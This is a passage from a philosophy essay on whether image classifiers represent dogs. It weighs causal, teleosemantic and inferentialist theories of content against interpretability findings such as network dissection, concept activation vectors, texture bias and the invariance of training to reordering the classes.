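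In the invented test, the asymmetry may even be reversed. The network output "dog" for all 43 dogs without snow but for only 2 of the 7 dogs in snow. If the engineer removed the network's sensitivity to snow, much of its response to dogs might disappear too. If she removed its sensitivity to the animals, the background alone might still activate index 0. The fundamental law would then connect index 0 with scenes without snow.

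Two objections in the encyclopedia entry also apply to networks. The network receives every dog as an array of pixel values, and the engineer could remove its response to any one of those arrays without removing its response to dogs in general. So it is hard to find a single law on which all the others depend. She could also write numbers directly into the last hidden layer and make index 0 the highest output without any picture, much as a surgeon's electrode might trigger a thought about dogs. That cause does not depend on dogs, so index 0 fails Fodor's second condition.

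Shea complains that nobody has explained where the asymmetry comes from. The natural explanation in people is that they mistake foxes for dogs, but this assumes that their state already means "dog", which is what the theory is supposed to explain. A trained network therefore has no clear asymmetry of the kind Fodor needs, and where it has one, it may not single out dogs as what the state means.

### Functions make room for error

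Teleosemantics is the family of theories on which a state's content depends on what the state was selected or trained to do. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because natural selection preserved past hearts for pumping it. A damaged heart still has this function, which is why we can say it is failing. Similarly, if index 0 has the function of indicating dogs, it misrepresents any wolf that activates it, no matter how often that happens.

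Dretske had a version of this idea in 1983. Information in his sense can never be false, so he needed something else to explain false beliefs. As a child learns what birds are from examples and corrections, she develops a mental state that responds to birds. If she then sees an aeroplane and says "bird", her belief is false because the aeroplane has triggered a state that developed to carry information about birds.

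Fodor objected that the lessons do not determine what the child has learned. If a fox had appeared just before the end of her last lesson about dogs, it would have triggered her new state too, so perhaps she learned "dog or fox". The teacher meant "dog", but a theory that relies on what the teacher meant explains content with more content. Fodor also doubted that learning stops at a definite moment.

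The doubt about when learning stops hardly arises for most classifiers, since engineers stop training at a definite step and then leave the weights fixed. The training labels also partly answer the objection about the fox. If a picture of a wolf without snow had appeared at the last step, index 0 (dog) might well have scored highest, but the training label would have been wolf. The loss would then have been large, and the correction would have lowered the dog score. So the arithmetic of training did treat dogs and wolves differently, although the difference depends on integer labels that people chose.

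There is also little point in talking about misrepresentation unless it helps explain something. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a network in which one part treats two different inputs as the same. We can naturally say that this part misrepresents the inputs, which may help explain why the network then outputs the wrong label.

### Which function?

Even when a state has a function, it can be unclear what that function is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes a case that troubled Dretske in 1986. Certain ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into the low-oxygen mud where they can survive. Someone with a bar magnet can draw them upward, which kills them. If the magnets' function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, they gave a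 wrong indication. But their function may be to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, in which case they worked perfectly.

Dretske suggested that a creature can represent the more distant thing only if it can learn any number of new ways to detect it. By that standard, a network with frozen weights represents nothing beyond its pixels. The requirement would also have ruled out content in animals' inborn senses, and he later seems to have dropped it.

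Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander disagree about what a state in an animal's visual system means, and the standard example is a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things. Millikan holds that the frog's state means that there is frog food, because food has to be present for the frog's response to do what it did when natural selection favoured it. Her theory also requires a consumer of that state, which in the frog is the mechanism that shoots out the tongue. Neander holds that the state means that there is something small, dark and moving, because that is what the visual system was selected to respond to. It cannot have been selected for responding to nutritional value, since it has never been sensitive to that.

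The two approaches give very different answers in a story by Paul Pietroski. Imaginary creatures called kimu acquire a mutation that makes them enjoy seeing red. Every morning they climb a hill to look at something red, which happens to keep them away from the predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Natural selection therefore favours the mutation. On Millikan's theory, the state that red causes in them means "no predators here". Pietroski finds this hard to believe, because the kimu would happily walk up to a red flag in the middle of a crowd of predators. Millikan accepts the result and says that what a state represents need not be what causes it.

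Nicholas Shea's more recent theory allows functions to come from learning as well as evolution. The system must produce some outcome in response to a range of inputs, a process such as learning must have stabilised this behaviour, and the system's inner states must be usefully related to things in its surroundings. Image classifiers seem well placed to meet these conditions, since they return "dog" for many different pictures and training stabilised that response. But the outcomes in Shea's theory are movements, actions and their consequences, and a classifier on its own only returns a number.

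This gap between returning a number and using it is a general problem for teleosemantics. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) accepts that natural selection can operate without prior content, but argues that selection can give a state content only in a system already organised to use such states. If that is right, training alone cannot turn a bare classifier's output into a representation.

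### What could training have selected for?

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) applies the idea of selection to language models, and the same reasoning covers image classifiers. According to the paper, training is a form of artificial selection that keeps the weights that reduce prediction error, so the function of a configuration of weights is its role in lowering the loss. It also notes that mutations are random, whereas the computer adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss.

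In evolution, a trait spreads after it has helped its bearers, whereas in training, the computer calculates which small change would help before making it. This difference seems not to matter much, because in both cases what the final arrangement achieves helps explain why it exists, and theories of function require little more than that.

It is harder to say what index 0 was selected for. There are at least three candidates, and which outputs count as errors depends on the candidate. Suppose index 0 gets the highest score for a wolf that annotators would mistake for a dog, and also for a cushion covered in dog-like fur.

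| What index 0 was selected to respond to | The wolf | The cushion |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | error | error |
| Pictures that annotators would call dogs | correct | error |
| A fur texture common to the dogs in the training set | correct, if it has the texture | correct |

The loss formula supports the view that the output represents what the annotators labelled "dog", since matching their labels lowers the loss even where they mislabelled wolves as dogs. Someone who thinks the output represents dogs can reply that the annotators were themselves responding to dogs. On this view, dogs explain why the labels had a consistent pattern for the network to learn, and the mislabelled wolves only made that pattern harder to learn.

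Neander's point about the frog makes the texture a serious candidate. Training can only strengthen sensitivities a network can have. Photographs don't show an animal's ancestry or DNA, so training on them could make a network sensitive to these only through how dogs look. If one texture separates the dogs in the training set from everything else, responding to that texture lowers the loss as much as responding to whole dogs would. In that case the network resembles the kimu. Millikan could say that the network's output is about dogs, given a suitable consumer, while Neander would say that it is about the texture.

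### What classifiers respond to

Finding out which features a network has come to respond to takes testing, and Dretske describes how one might do it. Everything that a child learns to call water contains oxygen, but this doesn't mean she has acquired a concept of oxygen. We can check by showing her samples that contain oxygen but are not water, such as rust and air. Researchers have tested image classifiers in a similar way, by separating features that normally go together.

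The best-known tests date from 2016 to 2019 and used networks that better ones have since replaced. In *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which all the wolves stood in snow and none of the huskies did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier returned "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

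The researchers then showed ten of the classifier's outputs to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Two outputs were wrong, one for a husky in snow and the other for a wolf without snow. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw which parts of each picture affected the output, three trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow.

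The researchers chose the photographs to produce this result, so we can't infer from it how often ordinary classifiers behave this way. It does show that an index named "wolf" can respond to snow and still look right most of the time, even to people with some training.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed people and ordinary networks pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 96 per cent of people's answers matched the shape, while 78 per cent of those from ResNet-50, a widely used network trained on ImageNet, matched the texture. The researchers then trained the same kind of network on copies of the ImageNet pictures repainted in random styles, so that texture no longer helped, and 81 per cent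 of its answers matched the shape. The class names and the design of the network had not changed, so the difference came from which features were useful in the training pictures.

Tom Burgert and colleagues (2025) revise this result in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They argue that forcing a choice between conflicting cues is misleading, so they suppressed shape, texture and colour separately and measured how much performance fell. The networks depended mostly on local shape, meaning small pieces of outline, though newer designs and training methods reduced this dependence considerably. The pattern also varied with subject matter. Networks for medical images relied more on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture. Texture is therefore a weaker candidate for the content of "dog" than it seemed in 2019. But local shape is not a whole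 dog either, and a network that depended on it alone might classify a jumble of ears and muzzles as a dog.

Networks can also use features that people do not notice. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) with CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They altered each picture slightly so that a trained network put it in a different, randomly chosen class, and they changed its training label to match. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat" but still look like a dog to a person. A new network trained only on these pictures classified 63 per cent of unaltered test pictures correctly, where guessing would give 10 per cent.

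The new network can only have learned this from the faint patterns that the alterations introduced, so those patterns must also occur in ordinary pictures and go with the right classes there. In a harder version, the researchers moved every label to the next class, so that the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still reached 44 per cent accuracy. However, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Ang Li and colleagues later found that such patterns were much less useful to networks trained by other methods, including ones that do not use labels.

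These patterns make it hard to infer an index's content from its class name. If a pattern too faint to see is correlated with dogs in the training set, training can select for that pattern just as it can select for fur. On Neander's approach, index 0 might then represent something nobody has a word for.

A correlation between a network's activations and a property can also arise by chance. Landau and Keren discuss a 2026 study in which Gröger and colleagues proved that larger networks offer more opportunities for such chance correlations. When Gröger's team corrected for this, many of the similarities that others had reported between the inner workings of different networks disappeared. So a correlation between some activation and dogs is weaker evidence in a large network than in a small one, unless someone checks how much correlation to expect by chance.

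### A network without a history

Teleosemantic theories, which explain content by functions, usually make content depend on the past. A 1987 thought experiment by the philosopher Donald Davidson makes this look strange. By coincidence, particles in a swamp form an exact physical copy of Davidson. The copy, called Swampman, talks to Davidson's friends, and none of them notices a difference. But he has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything, so on the usual teleosemantic theories his words and thoughts are about nothing. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) calls this result arguably bad.

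Suppose a network's weights are set at random and happen to match those of a trained classifier exactly. Both networks give the same output for every picture, and by Dretske's definition of information, those outputs carry the same information about dogs. But only the trained network's output has a function, so only that network makes a mistake when it returns "dog" for a wolf.

Millikan and Neander reply that our intuitions about Swampman are wrong. Before people knew what water was, they found it natural to suppose that there could be water without H₂O, and they were mistaken. Similarly, content may turn out to depend on history even if nobody would have guessed it. David Papineau replies that teleosemantics is a theory about the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. Others, such as Bence Nanay, define a trait's function by what it would contribute now, regardless of its past. Shea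 grants that a new Swampman has no settled content, but Landau and Keren point out that on Shea's theory Swampman would acquire it by interacting with his surroundings and learning from the results.

Denying content to the lucky network is easier than denying it to Swampman. Much of the reluctance to deny Swampman content comes from the thought that he must be conscious, and that if something seems red to him, he is already representing something. Few people would say this about a three-class image classifier. The lucky network might also soon gain a function. If engineers tested it and kept it because it worked, they would have selected it for what it does.

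Users usually receive a classifier as a copied file. Such a copy differs from Davidson's Swampman because copying preserves the arrangement that training produced, whereas nobody made Swampman by copying. But if content depends on history, two networks with identical weights could differ in content. Training one network on examples sorted by species and another on examples sorted by fur could in principle produce the same weights. Labeling a wolf with dog-like fur "dog" would then be an error for the first network but not the second, and nobody could tell which network was which by inspecting the weights.

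Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that some language models trained only on text can have states that refer to things in the world, because further training on human feedback gives them the right causal and historical connections. Models trained on images as well might lack such states. If this is right, giving a network a photograph of a dog does not guarantee that anything inside the network is about dogs.

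### Tracking and playing a role

Much of the dispute between tracking theories and Brandom may come from using one word for two things. Huw Price makes this suggestion about representation in general. His *Two expressivist programmes, two bifurcations* (2013) separates external representation, which means varying with something in the environment, from internal representation, which means having a certain role in a system, such as a role in reasoning. A fuel gauge represents externally, while a claim that someone can use as a premise represents internally, whether or not it tracks anything.

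On this distinction, index 0 in the invented test is an external representation of something, since it varies with dogs and even more closely with the absence of snow. In a bare classifier, it is not an internal representation, because nothing in the system reasons from it. The output can therefore carry information about the world, as Dretske holds, and still be a mere label, as Sellars holds. The same is true of the squawk of Brandom's parrot, which tracks red things but plays no part in any reasoning.

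Not everyone would accept this reconciliation. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly distinguish referential grounding, which connects a representation of dogs with actual dogs, from relational grounding, which connects it with representations such as "pet" and "furry". They count inferential role as relational, and they hold that only referential grounding can give a system's states meaning of their own. Price, by contrast, mostly rejects external representation and links the meaning of statements to how people use them, according to Capps's *Radical Pragmatism* (2014).

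Price's distinction also doesn't settle whether the ten wolves were errors. As an external representation, index 0 varies with dogs to one degree and with snow to another, and a wolf that activates it is one more case in the table. To call that case a mistake, we need a standard that the output fails to meet. Teleosemanticists look for that standard in training, and Brandom in what people hold one another to when they call something a dog.

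## What the hidden layers represent

A classifier's hidden layers may be better candidates than its output for representing dogs. In the three-class network, each score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, the last hidden layer. If those numbers stood for fur and long muzzles, or for dogs, the output might get its content from them. To find out, we need a way to tell whether a hidden state represents a feature or merely varies with it.

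### Tests for a representation

Neuroscientists face the same question about brains. *The physics of representation* (Poldrack, 2020) explains that they usually say neurons represent a feature if the neurons' activity varies systematically with it. For example, certain cells in an animal's hippocampus fire most when the animal is in a particular place, so neuroscientists say that these cells represent that place.

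Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, sets a higher standard for networks. Part of a network represents a concept only if it is active for instances of the concept, and if removing or altering that part changes the role the concept plays in the network's predictions. If we add that a representation can be mistaken, we get four tests:

- Can someone decode the feature, that is, work out from the state whether the feature is present?
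- Do later stages of the network use the state?
- Does changing the state change the output in the way its supposed content predicts?
- Can the state occur when the feature is absent, and does this help explain the network's mistakes?

Decoding is the easiest test to pass. Suppose we add a third unit to h that is 1 when the picture shows snow and 0 otherwise, and give it a weight of zero in every row of W. Anyone who reads this unit can tell whether there is snow in the picture. But switching it from 0 to 1 doesn't change the dog, wolf or cat scores, so the network doesn't use the information.

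Brain research has run into a similar problem. The fusiform face area, a region on the underside of the brain, responds more to faces than to other objects, and in 1997 Nancy Kanwisher's team proposed that it specialises in faces. Other researchers then found that it also responds when bird-watchers look at birds and when car experts look at cars. Researchers can tell from its activity patterns whether someone is looking at a cat, a chair or a pair of scissors, but this doesn't settle whether the brain uses the region to recognise scissors. Statistical models can help by estimating how much each feature adds to a prediction of the activity, but, as Poldrack points out, only for features that someone thought to include.

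Changing a state gives better evidence. For the dog photograph, h is (2, 1) and the scores are 3 for dog, 1 for wolf and 0 for cat. Suppose we think the first unit represents a long muzzle. Setting it to 0 should then lower the dog and wolf scores and raise the cat score. The new scores are 1, −1 and 2, as predicted, and the output changes to cat. But we would have made the same prediction if we had thought the unit represents body size, since dogs and wolves tend to be larger than cats. So the test rules out some contents but can leave several others.

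A pug with a toy fish in its mouth might activate the long-muzzle unit. The hidden state would then be mistaken, even though the output "dog" would be correct. Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, allows for such lucky cases but expects mistakes in a hidden layer to usually cause wrong outputs.

### Network dissection

In 2017 David Bau and colleagues introduced network dissection, a method for finding concepts in individual parts of an image network. It requires pictures in which people have marked the regions that show, say, dogs, wheels or grass. A computer runs these pictures through a trained network and records the activity of one channel, which is a group of units that apply the same weights at different positions in the picture. It then takes the places where the channel is most active and measures how well they match the marked regions:

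IoU = area in both regions / area in at least one of them

IoU stands for "intersection over union". If a channel is highly active over 100 squares of a grid, a dog covers 120 squares, and 60 squares belong to both regions, the score is 60/160, or about 0.38. A score of 1 means the two regions coincide.

Bau's team found channels that matched colours, textures, parts and whole objects. One network had learned only to classify scenes, but some of its channels responded to aeroplanes, which presumably helped it recognise hangars and airfields. The matches became worse when the researchers mixed the channels' activity, so they were not accidental.

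Freiesleben finds the numbers unimpressive. The best examples that Bau's team displayed scored only about 0.3, and the threshold for linking a channel to a concept was 0.04. Two 52-square regions reach that threshold if they share just 4 squares. Even in the network with the clearest results, most channels did not reach the threshold for any concept, and only about a quarter of the concepts matched any channel.

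However, a channel can reliably indicate a concept and still score low for it, because the score measures how well two regions overlap. If a channel responds only to dogs' noses, and a nose takes up 5 of the 100 squares that a dog covers, the channel scores 0.05 for "dog" even if nothing but a dog ever activates it.

The method is also limited to the concepts that people marked. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, compares this to choosing the best explanation from a list that may not include the true one. If the list contains "aeroplane" but not "shiny tube with horizontal bars", a channel that responds to such tubes will count as an aeroplane detector. People who inspect the pictures themselves face the same difficulty, because the same region fits both descriptions.

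### Are concepts stored in single units?

Network dissection tests whether a unit is active in the right places, but not whether the network uses it. Bau's group tested this in 2018 by removing units. Removing one had little effect on overall accuracy, but reduced accuracy on the class it affected by about 8 per cent on average, and by 50 per cent in one extreme case. Freiesleben takes this as evidence against the view that networks store human concepts in single units. He adds that one network had up to 37 units linked to "airplane", and expects that removing all of them would do little harm.

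The small effect of removing one unit is evidence against that view. But we would also expect a small effect if 37 units contributed together, and the network could then represent aeroplanes without any one unit doing so. Removing all 37 together would be a better test of whether the group represents aeroplanes. Freiesleben predicts the outcome of that test but does not report a result.

Other evidence suggests that networks spread concepts over many units. Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos found that discouraging single units from responding selectively to particular classes during training could improve a network's performance, while encouraging such selectivity made performance worse. Some units also respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars, perhaps because this lets a network fit more concepts into limited space.

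Engineers often reuse the hidden layers of one network for a new task, with good results even when they have few new examples, so these layers must respond to something more general than quirks of the original pictures. Freiesleben thinks that networks probably learn some concepts that people have and others that people lack. He counts Räz among those who think single units store concepts, but Räz writes that concepts are not represented only by individual neurons.

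### Concept activation vectors

If concepts are spread over many units, we can look for them in the activity of a whole layer. In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues proposed a method for this called testing with concept activation vectors. A researcher who wants to know whether a classifier relies on snow collects some pictures with snow and some random pictures without it. She runs them through the network and records one layer's activity for each picture. She then fits a simple statistical model to find the flat boundary that best separates the two groups. The concept activation vector is the direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the pictures with snow.

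The next step is to find out what happens to a class score if h moves a little in this direction. Suppose the vector for snow in the three-class network is v = (0.6, −0.8). The effect on each score is the product of v with that class's row of W:

- dog: 1×0.6 + 1×(−0.8) = −0.2
- wolf: 1×0.6 + (−1)×(−0.8) = 1.4
- cat: (−1)×0.6 + 2×(−0.8) = −2.2

A step of length 1 changes the scores for the dog photograph from 3, 1 and 0 to 2.8, 2.4 and −2.2. A second step gives wolf the highest score. This network therefore uses snow as evidence for wolves.

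In the last hidden layer, the step has the same effect on every picture. In earlier layers, the effect varies, so Kim's team calculated the share of pictures in a class for which a small step raises that class's score. A result of 0.9 for snow and wolf would mean that the step raises the wolf score for 90 per cent of the wolf pictures. The result does not measure how much the score rises, so a concept could have a high result but little effect on the score. Using this method, Kim's team found that one well-known network associated aprons with women.

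Concept activation vectors come closer to a causal test than network dissection does, and the researcher can choose any concept she can illustrate. But the network receives only her pictures. In an example Freiesleben imagines, basketballs are the only orange things in the pictures, so the vector might stand for orange instead of basketballs. The method also can't find concepts people have no examples of, and it misses any information that a flat boundary can't separate.

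Räz concludes that these methods are promising but unreliable on their own, because a set of examples never fully determines a concept. In an earlier version of the paper, *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?* (2022), he suggests applying several methods to the same network. If methods with different weaknesses identify the same concept, we have more reason to trust them. This would help with weaknesses that the methods don't share, but if the wolves in every set of pictures appear in snow, every method might fail to separate wolves from snow.

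### Inferences inside the network

Räz thinks there is also evidence that networks learn something about the meaning of concepts, which bears directly on Brandom's argument. He distinguishes a concept's extension, the things that fall under it, from its meaning, which includes inferential relations such as that cats are animals and usually have fur. His evidence that networks learn some of these relations is that they develop concepts they use for several classes, such as fur for cats and dogs, or aeroplanes for hangars and airfields.

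If he is right, hidden states have consequences inside the system, which the output of a bare classifier lacks. For example, activity in the aeroplane channels raises the score for "hangar". The network moves from one classification to another, somewhat like a person who thinks "There's an aeroplane, so this may be a hangar". Other features can lower the score again, much as further information can defeat an inference.

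But the step from fur to "cat", or from aeroplanes to "hangar", goes in the wrong direction to make the output a description. In Dummett's terms, fur and aeroplanes are circumstances in which the network applies the class. For "cat" to describe, something would have to follow from it, such as that the animal has fur, and a bare classifier takes no such step. Räz's own example, that a cat is an animal, is also harder to find in a network than the link between fur and cats, because a network can sort cats from dogs perfectly without distinguishing animals from anything else.

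Brandom could also deny that the aeroplane channels describe anything. A channel that raises a score may not be giving a reason, just as a parrot that says "That's coloured" after "That's red" isn't giving one. Räz uses a deliberately undemanding notion of concepts, which associates them with abilities. His evidence is good by that standard, but it doesn't show that the network treats aeroplanes as a reason for anything.

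### Content as position

The numbers in h can also be used as coordinates. The dog photograph is then the point (2, 1) on a plane, and in a layer with 2,048 units it would be a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions. The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that the content of a state depends on its position in such a space, a view he called state-space semantics. In his earlier version, each axis stood for a feature, and a point's content was a combination of these features.

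Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that networks with different numbers of units could then never have states with the same content. If the axes of one network stand for "wet" and "drinkable", and another has a third axis for "H₂O", their points mean different things. Brains also differ in their number of neurons, so this would make it hard for two people to share a thought.

In 1998 Churchland changed his proposal. He now held that a point's content depends on its position relative to other contentful points and on its causal relations to things in the environment. He drew on experiments by Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell, who trained networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The networks received the samples in different formats and had between 1 and 10 hidden units. For each network, Laakso and Cottrell ranked all 196,251 pairs of samples by their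 distance in the hidden layer. The rankings were very similar across networks, except for those with only one or two hidden units. So networks with different numbers of hidden units can arrange the same things in much the same way.

Fodor and Lepore replied that it makes no sense to talk of similar contents unless contents can also be identical. Shea agrees, but points out that Churchland's view allows for identical contents. Two networks with perfectly matching rankings would have states with the same content, even if this rarely happens in practice.

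Shea proposes that the vehicles of content are clusters, groups of points that lie close together. After training, pictures of the same kind often form clusters, and the next layer treats nearby points similarly. A cluster represents a property that its training examples share, that distinguishes them from the examples in other clusters, and that is relevant to what the outputs represent. For example, Jeffrey Elman trained a network to predict the next word in a text. Its hidden layer came to separate nouns from verbs, and nouns for living things from other nouns, although nobody had given it these categories.

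Shea argues that we need such contents to explain how a network can be right about pictures it has never seen. A new picture's pixels may not match those of any training picture, but the picture lands in an existing cluster because it has the property the cluster represents. When a picture without this property lands there, the cluster misrepresents it.

On this theory, however, the output cannot inherit its content from the hidden layers, because what a cluster represents depends partly on its relevance to what the outputs represent. In networks trained on labels, Shea takes the outputs' content from the intentions of the people who built the networks, though he allows that another theory, such as teleosemantics, could supply it instead.

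We could instead use a tracking theory to determine the content of the hidden states first. The output might then inherit content such as "furry, long-muzzled and fairly large" from them. This content would be the network's own, but it might not be "dog", and Brandom would still call the output a compound label.

### Content as a gloss

The philosopher Frances Egan doubts that there is such a content. On her view, a computational theory explains a system by specifying the mathematical function it computes. The claim that a state represents an edge or a dog is a gloss that researchers add to connect the mathematics with the ability they want to explain. The best gloss depends partly on their interests. For h, the theory would consist of the weights, sums and nonlinear functions, and "long muzzle" would be a helpful gloss on them.

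Shea's argument about new pictures counts somewhat against this view. If the network succeeds because new dogs share a property with the dogs it was trained on, that would be true even if nobody had interpreted the hidden layer. Egan could accept this and still deny that it gives the layer a single content. The network's success on ordinary photographs might depend equally on long muzzles and on a kind of outline that goes with them, and we might choose one or the other as the content depending on whether we are explaining the network's successes or its mistakes.

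### Do networks converge on the same contents?

If content depends on relative position, we can compare the contents of different networks by comparing how they arrange the same items. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues found that as models improve, their internal arrangements become more alike, even when one model works with pictures and the other with text. They suggested that the models are converging because they all approximate the same underlying reality, an idea they called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

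*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) attributes part of this apparent convergence to the way researchers measure it. Many similarity scores are above zero even for unrelated networks, and they rise with the number of units in a layer. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Comparing a 12-layer network with a 24-layer one gives 288 chances to find a high score, and deeper networks give more.

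To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that each picture had the wrong one, and recalculated the final score many times. They counted only the amount by which the real score exceeded what shuffling usually produced. They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 pictures with their captions. Scores on one widely used measure of overall similarity correlated with the language models' ability at 0.86 before the correction, but only 0.45 after it.

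A measure of shared neighbours held up much better, and its correlation with ability stayed near 0.85 after the correction. For each item, it counts how many of the ten nearest items in one model are also among the ten nearest in the other. Unrelated models would share about 1 per cent of neighbours by chance (10 out of 1,023). So better models increasingly place the same items close together, but there is little evidence that the distances or the overall arrangement match. Gröger and colleagues present this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, not a refutation. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, similarly argue that shared neighbours cannot establish the much stronger kind of agreement proposed in the hypothesis.

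Landau and Keren use the result to argue more generally that matching arrangements do not determine what any state represents. (They say the proof is about chance correlations between activations and properties, but it is about similarity scores between networks.) Suppose that every wolf in a set of photographs stands in snow and no dog does. One network might group the photographs by animal and another by background, and their arrangements could match perfectly. We could not learn from the comparison whether either network represents wolves, snow or both. This is the disjunction problem again, and agreement between networks doesn't solve it, because networks trained on similar pictures can pick up the same misleading correlation.

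This criticism would not have surprised Churchland, whose revised proposal includes causal relations to the environment as well as position. But those causal relations must then largely determine what a network represents, and they face the same difficulties as other tracking theories. Testing the two networks on photographs of wolves without snow would distinguish them, but comparing their arrangements would then be useful only because someone had chosen the right photographs.

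### Sellars's robot

Sellars thought that a system could represent its surroundings without describing them. In *Being and Being Known* (1960), he distinguished signifying from picturing. Words and thoughts signify as part of a practice with rules, in which people can criticise one another's inferences. Picturing is a causal relation between two structures, such as a map in an animal's brain and the terrain around it. *In Defense of Picturing* (Sachs 2018) argues that picturing deserves more attention than most followers of Sellars have given it.

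Sellars illustrates picturing with a robot that sends out radiation and records what comes back on a tape. As the robot moves around, it adjusts better to its surroundings, and its tape comes to contain an "increasingly adequate and detailed picture of its environment". We can use how well the tape maps the world to explain how the robot gets around, without supposing that the robot means anything by what it records.

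Sellars says that the robot adds to its tape by deductive and inductive "inferences", but he puts the word in quotation marks, along with "observations" and "conduct". The robot goes through steps that resemble inferences, but it does not take part in a practice where shared rules make such steps right or wrong. Picturing therefore does not require inference in the sense that matters to Brandom, though it may require something like it.

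Sachs thinks neuroscience needs this distinction. Neuroscientists explain the behavior of animals that have no language by maps and other structures in the brain that resemble parts of the world. If all representation required language, it would also be hard to explain how a child learns one, since she must first distinguish the sounds and actions of the people around her. Sachs suggests that she can do this by picturing her social surroundings, and that she learns to signify later.

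The distinction lets Sellars accept much of the evidence about hidden layers. A layer that places dogs near wolves and far from cats partly matches the similarities among the animals, and images of real animals helped to produce that arrangement. The layer might therefore picture the animals to some degree, even though the word "dog" at the output is only a label.

But Sellars thought a picture needs more than a matching structure. He held that a map is a map because of its role in practical reasoning about getting around. Sachs (2021), in *A Cybernetic Theory of Persons*, traces this to cybernetics, the study of systems that correct themselves by feedback, and uses Sellars's comparison with a gramophone record, whose grooves picture the music only because of how people make and play records. A classifier receives feedback during training, when each error changes its weights. Once training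 stops, a classifier on its own has no surroundings to navigate, and nothing that happens after an output corrects its hidden layers.

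## Implications and exclusions among the outputs

A bare classifier does nothing further with its winning index, but it computes a score for every class, and the scores are related. Softmax makes them sum to one, so a higher score for "dog" leaves less for "cat" and the other classes. After training, a picture of a dog often gets a higher score for "wolf" than for "cat". If such relations amounted to exclusions and implications, the output list would already give "dog" a small inferential role. Engineers have also built networks in which "husky" implies "dog" by design, and these are a harder case for anyone who thinks classifiers only label.

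### Reordering the classes

Class names do no work in ordinary training, and a short proof shows why. Take any permutation π, a rule that moves each class from its index k to a new index π(k), and apply it in two places. In the training data, change every training label y to π(y). In the last layer, move row k of W and entry k of b to position π(k). The hidden layers stay as they were, so each picture still produces the same h, and every class keeps its score at its new position:

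z′_π(k) = z_k

The denominator of the softmax adds up the same exponentials in a different order, so the probabilities move with their classes too. The loss on any example is therefore the same as before:

L′ = −log p′_π(y) = −log p_y = L

The correction for each score is the computed probability minus the target, and both have moved to the same new position. The hidden layers therefore receive the same corrections as before, and the two networks stay identical throughout training, apart from the order of their outputs. (The initial weights are random, so no order of the rows is likelier than another at the start.)

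Suppose we swap dog and cat in the three-class network. The dog photograph now has the training label 2 and scores of 0, 1 and 3, and its loss is still about 0.17.

The class name is therefore external to the network. Training would go the same way if the table of names listed "teapot" for the index used for dog pictures.

The index can still be connected with dogs, because the proof permutes the training labels and the weights together. If we change only the label, so that the dog photograph has the label 2 but keeps the scores 3, 1 and 0, the loss rises to 3.17, and training begins to tie index 2 to dogs. The pairing of pictures with indices therefore matters a great deal, which is all a tracking theory needs. Unlike Chalmers's permutation of "dog" and "cat", which kept the pattern of inferences but changed what the words were about, this permutation keeps the connection with dogs and only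 moves it to a different index.

The proof also does not show whether the network has learned relations among the classes. The rows of W for dog and wolf may be very similar, and reordering the classes does not change that.

Some training methods do use relations among classes. *When Labels Have Structure* (2026) describes a loss that takes a class hierarchy into account. On photographs of aircraft, it matched or beat the ordinary loss in 59 of 70 aircraft families, with a mean gain of 7.21 per cent in picking the right family. Reordering the classes alone would change such a loss, but reordering the hierarchy along with them would leave it the same. So the hierarchy does the work there, and the names still do none. (Models that take class names as text are another matter.)

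### Exclusion by arithmetic

Brandom holds that a claim's inferential role includes what the claim rules out. Softmax outputs seem incompatible in this way because their probabilities must sum to 1. If the dog score rises from 3 to 4, the probability of wolf falls from 0.11 to 0.05 and that of cat from 0.04 to 0.02.

Softmax treats any list of classes as mutually exclusive, even when they overlap. Suppose the classes are dog, pet and wolf, and a photograph of a dog gets the scores 3, 3 and 0. The probabilities are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. If the dog is wearing a collar and this raises only the pet score, to 4, the probability of pet rises to 0.72 and that of dog falls to 0.27, even though a collar is no evidence against the animal being a dog. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, the network cannot give both dog and pet a probability above one half, even when the animal is obviously both.

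The competition among outputs makes sense if the probabilities concern which label an annotator gave the picture. Each picture has only one training label, so having the label "dog" excludes having the label "pet". But this exclusion is between labels, and it holds whether or not something can be both a dog and a pet.

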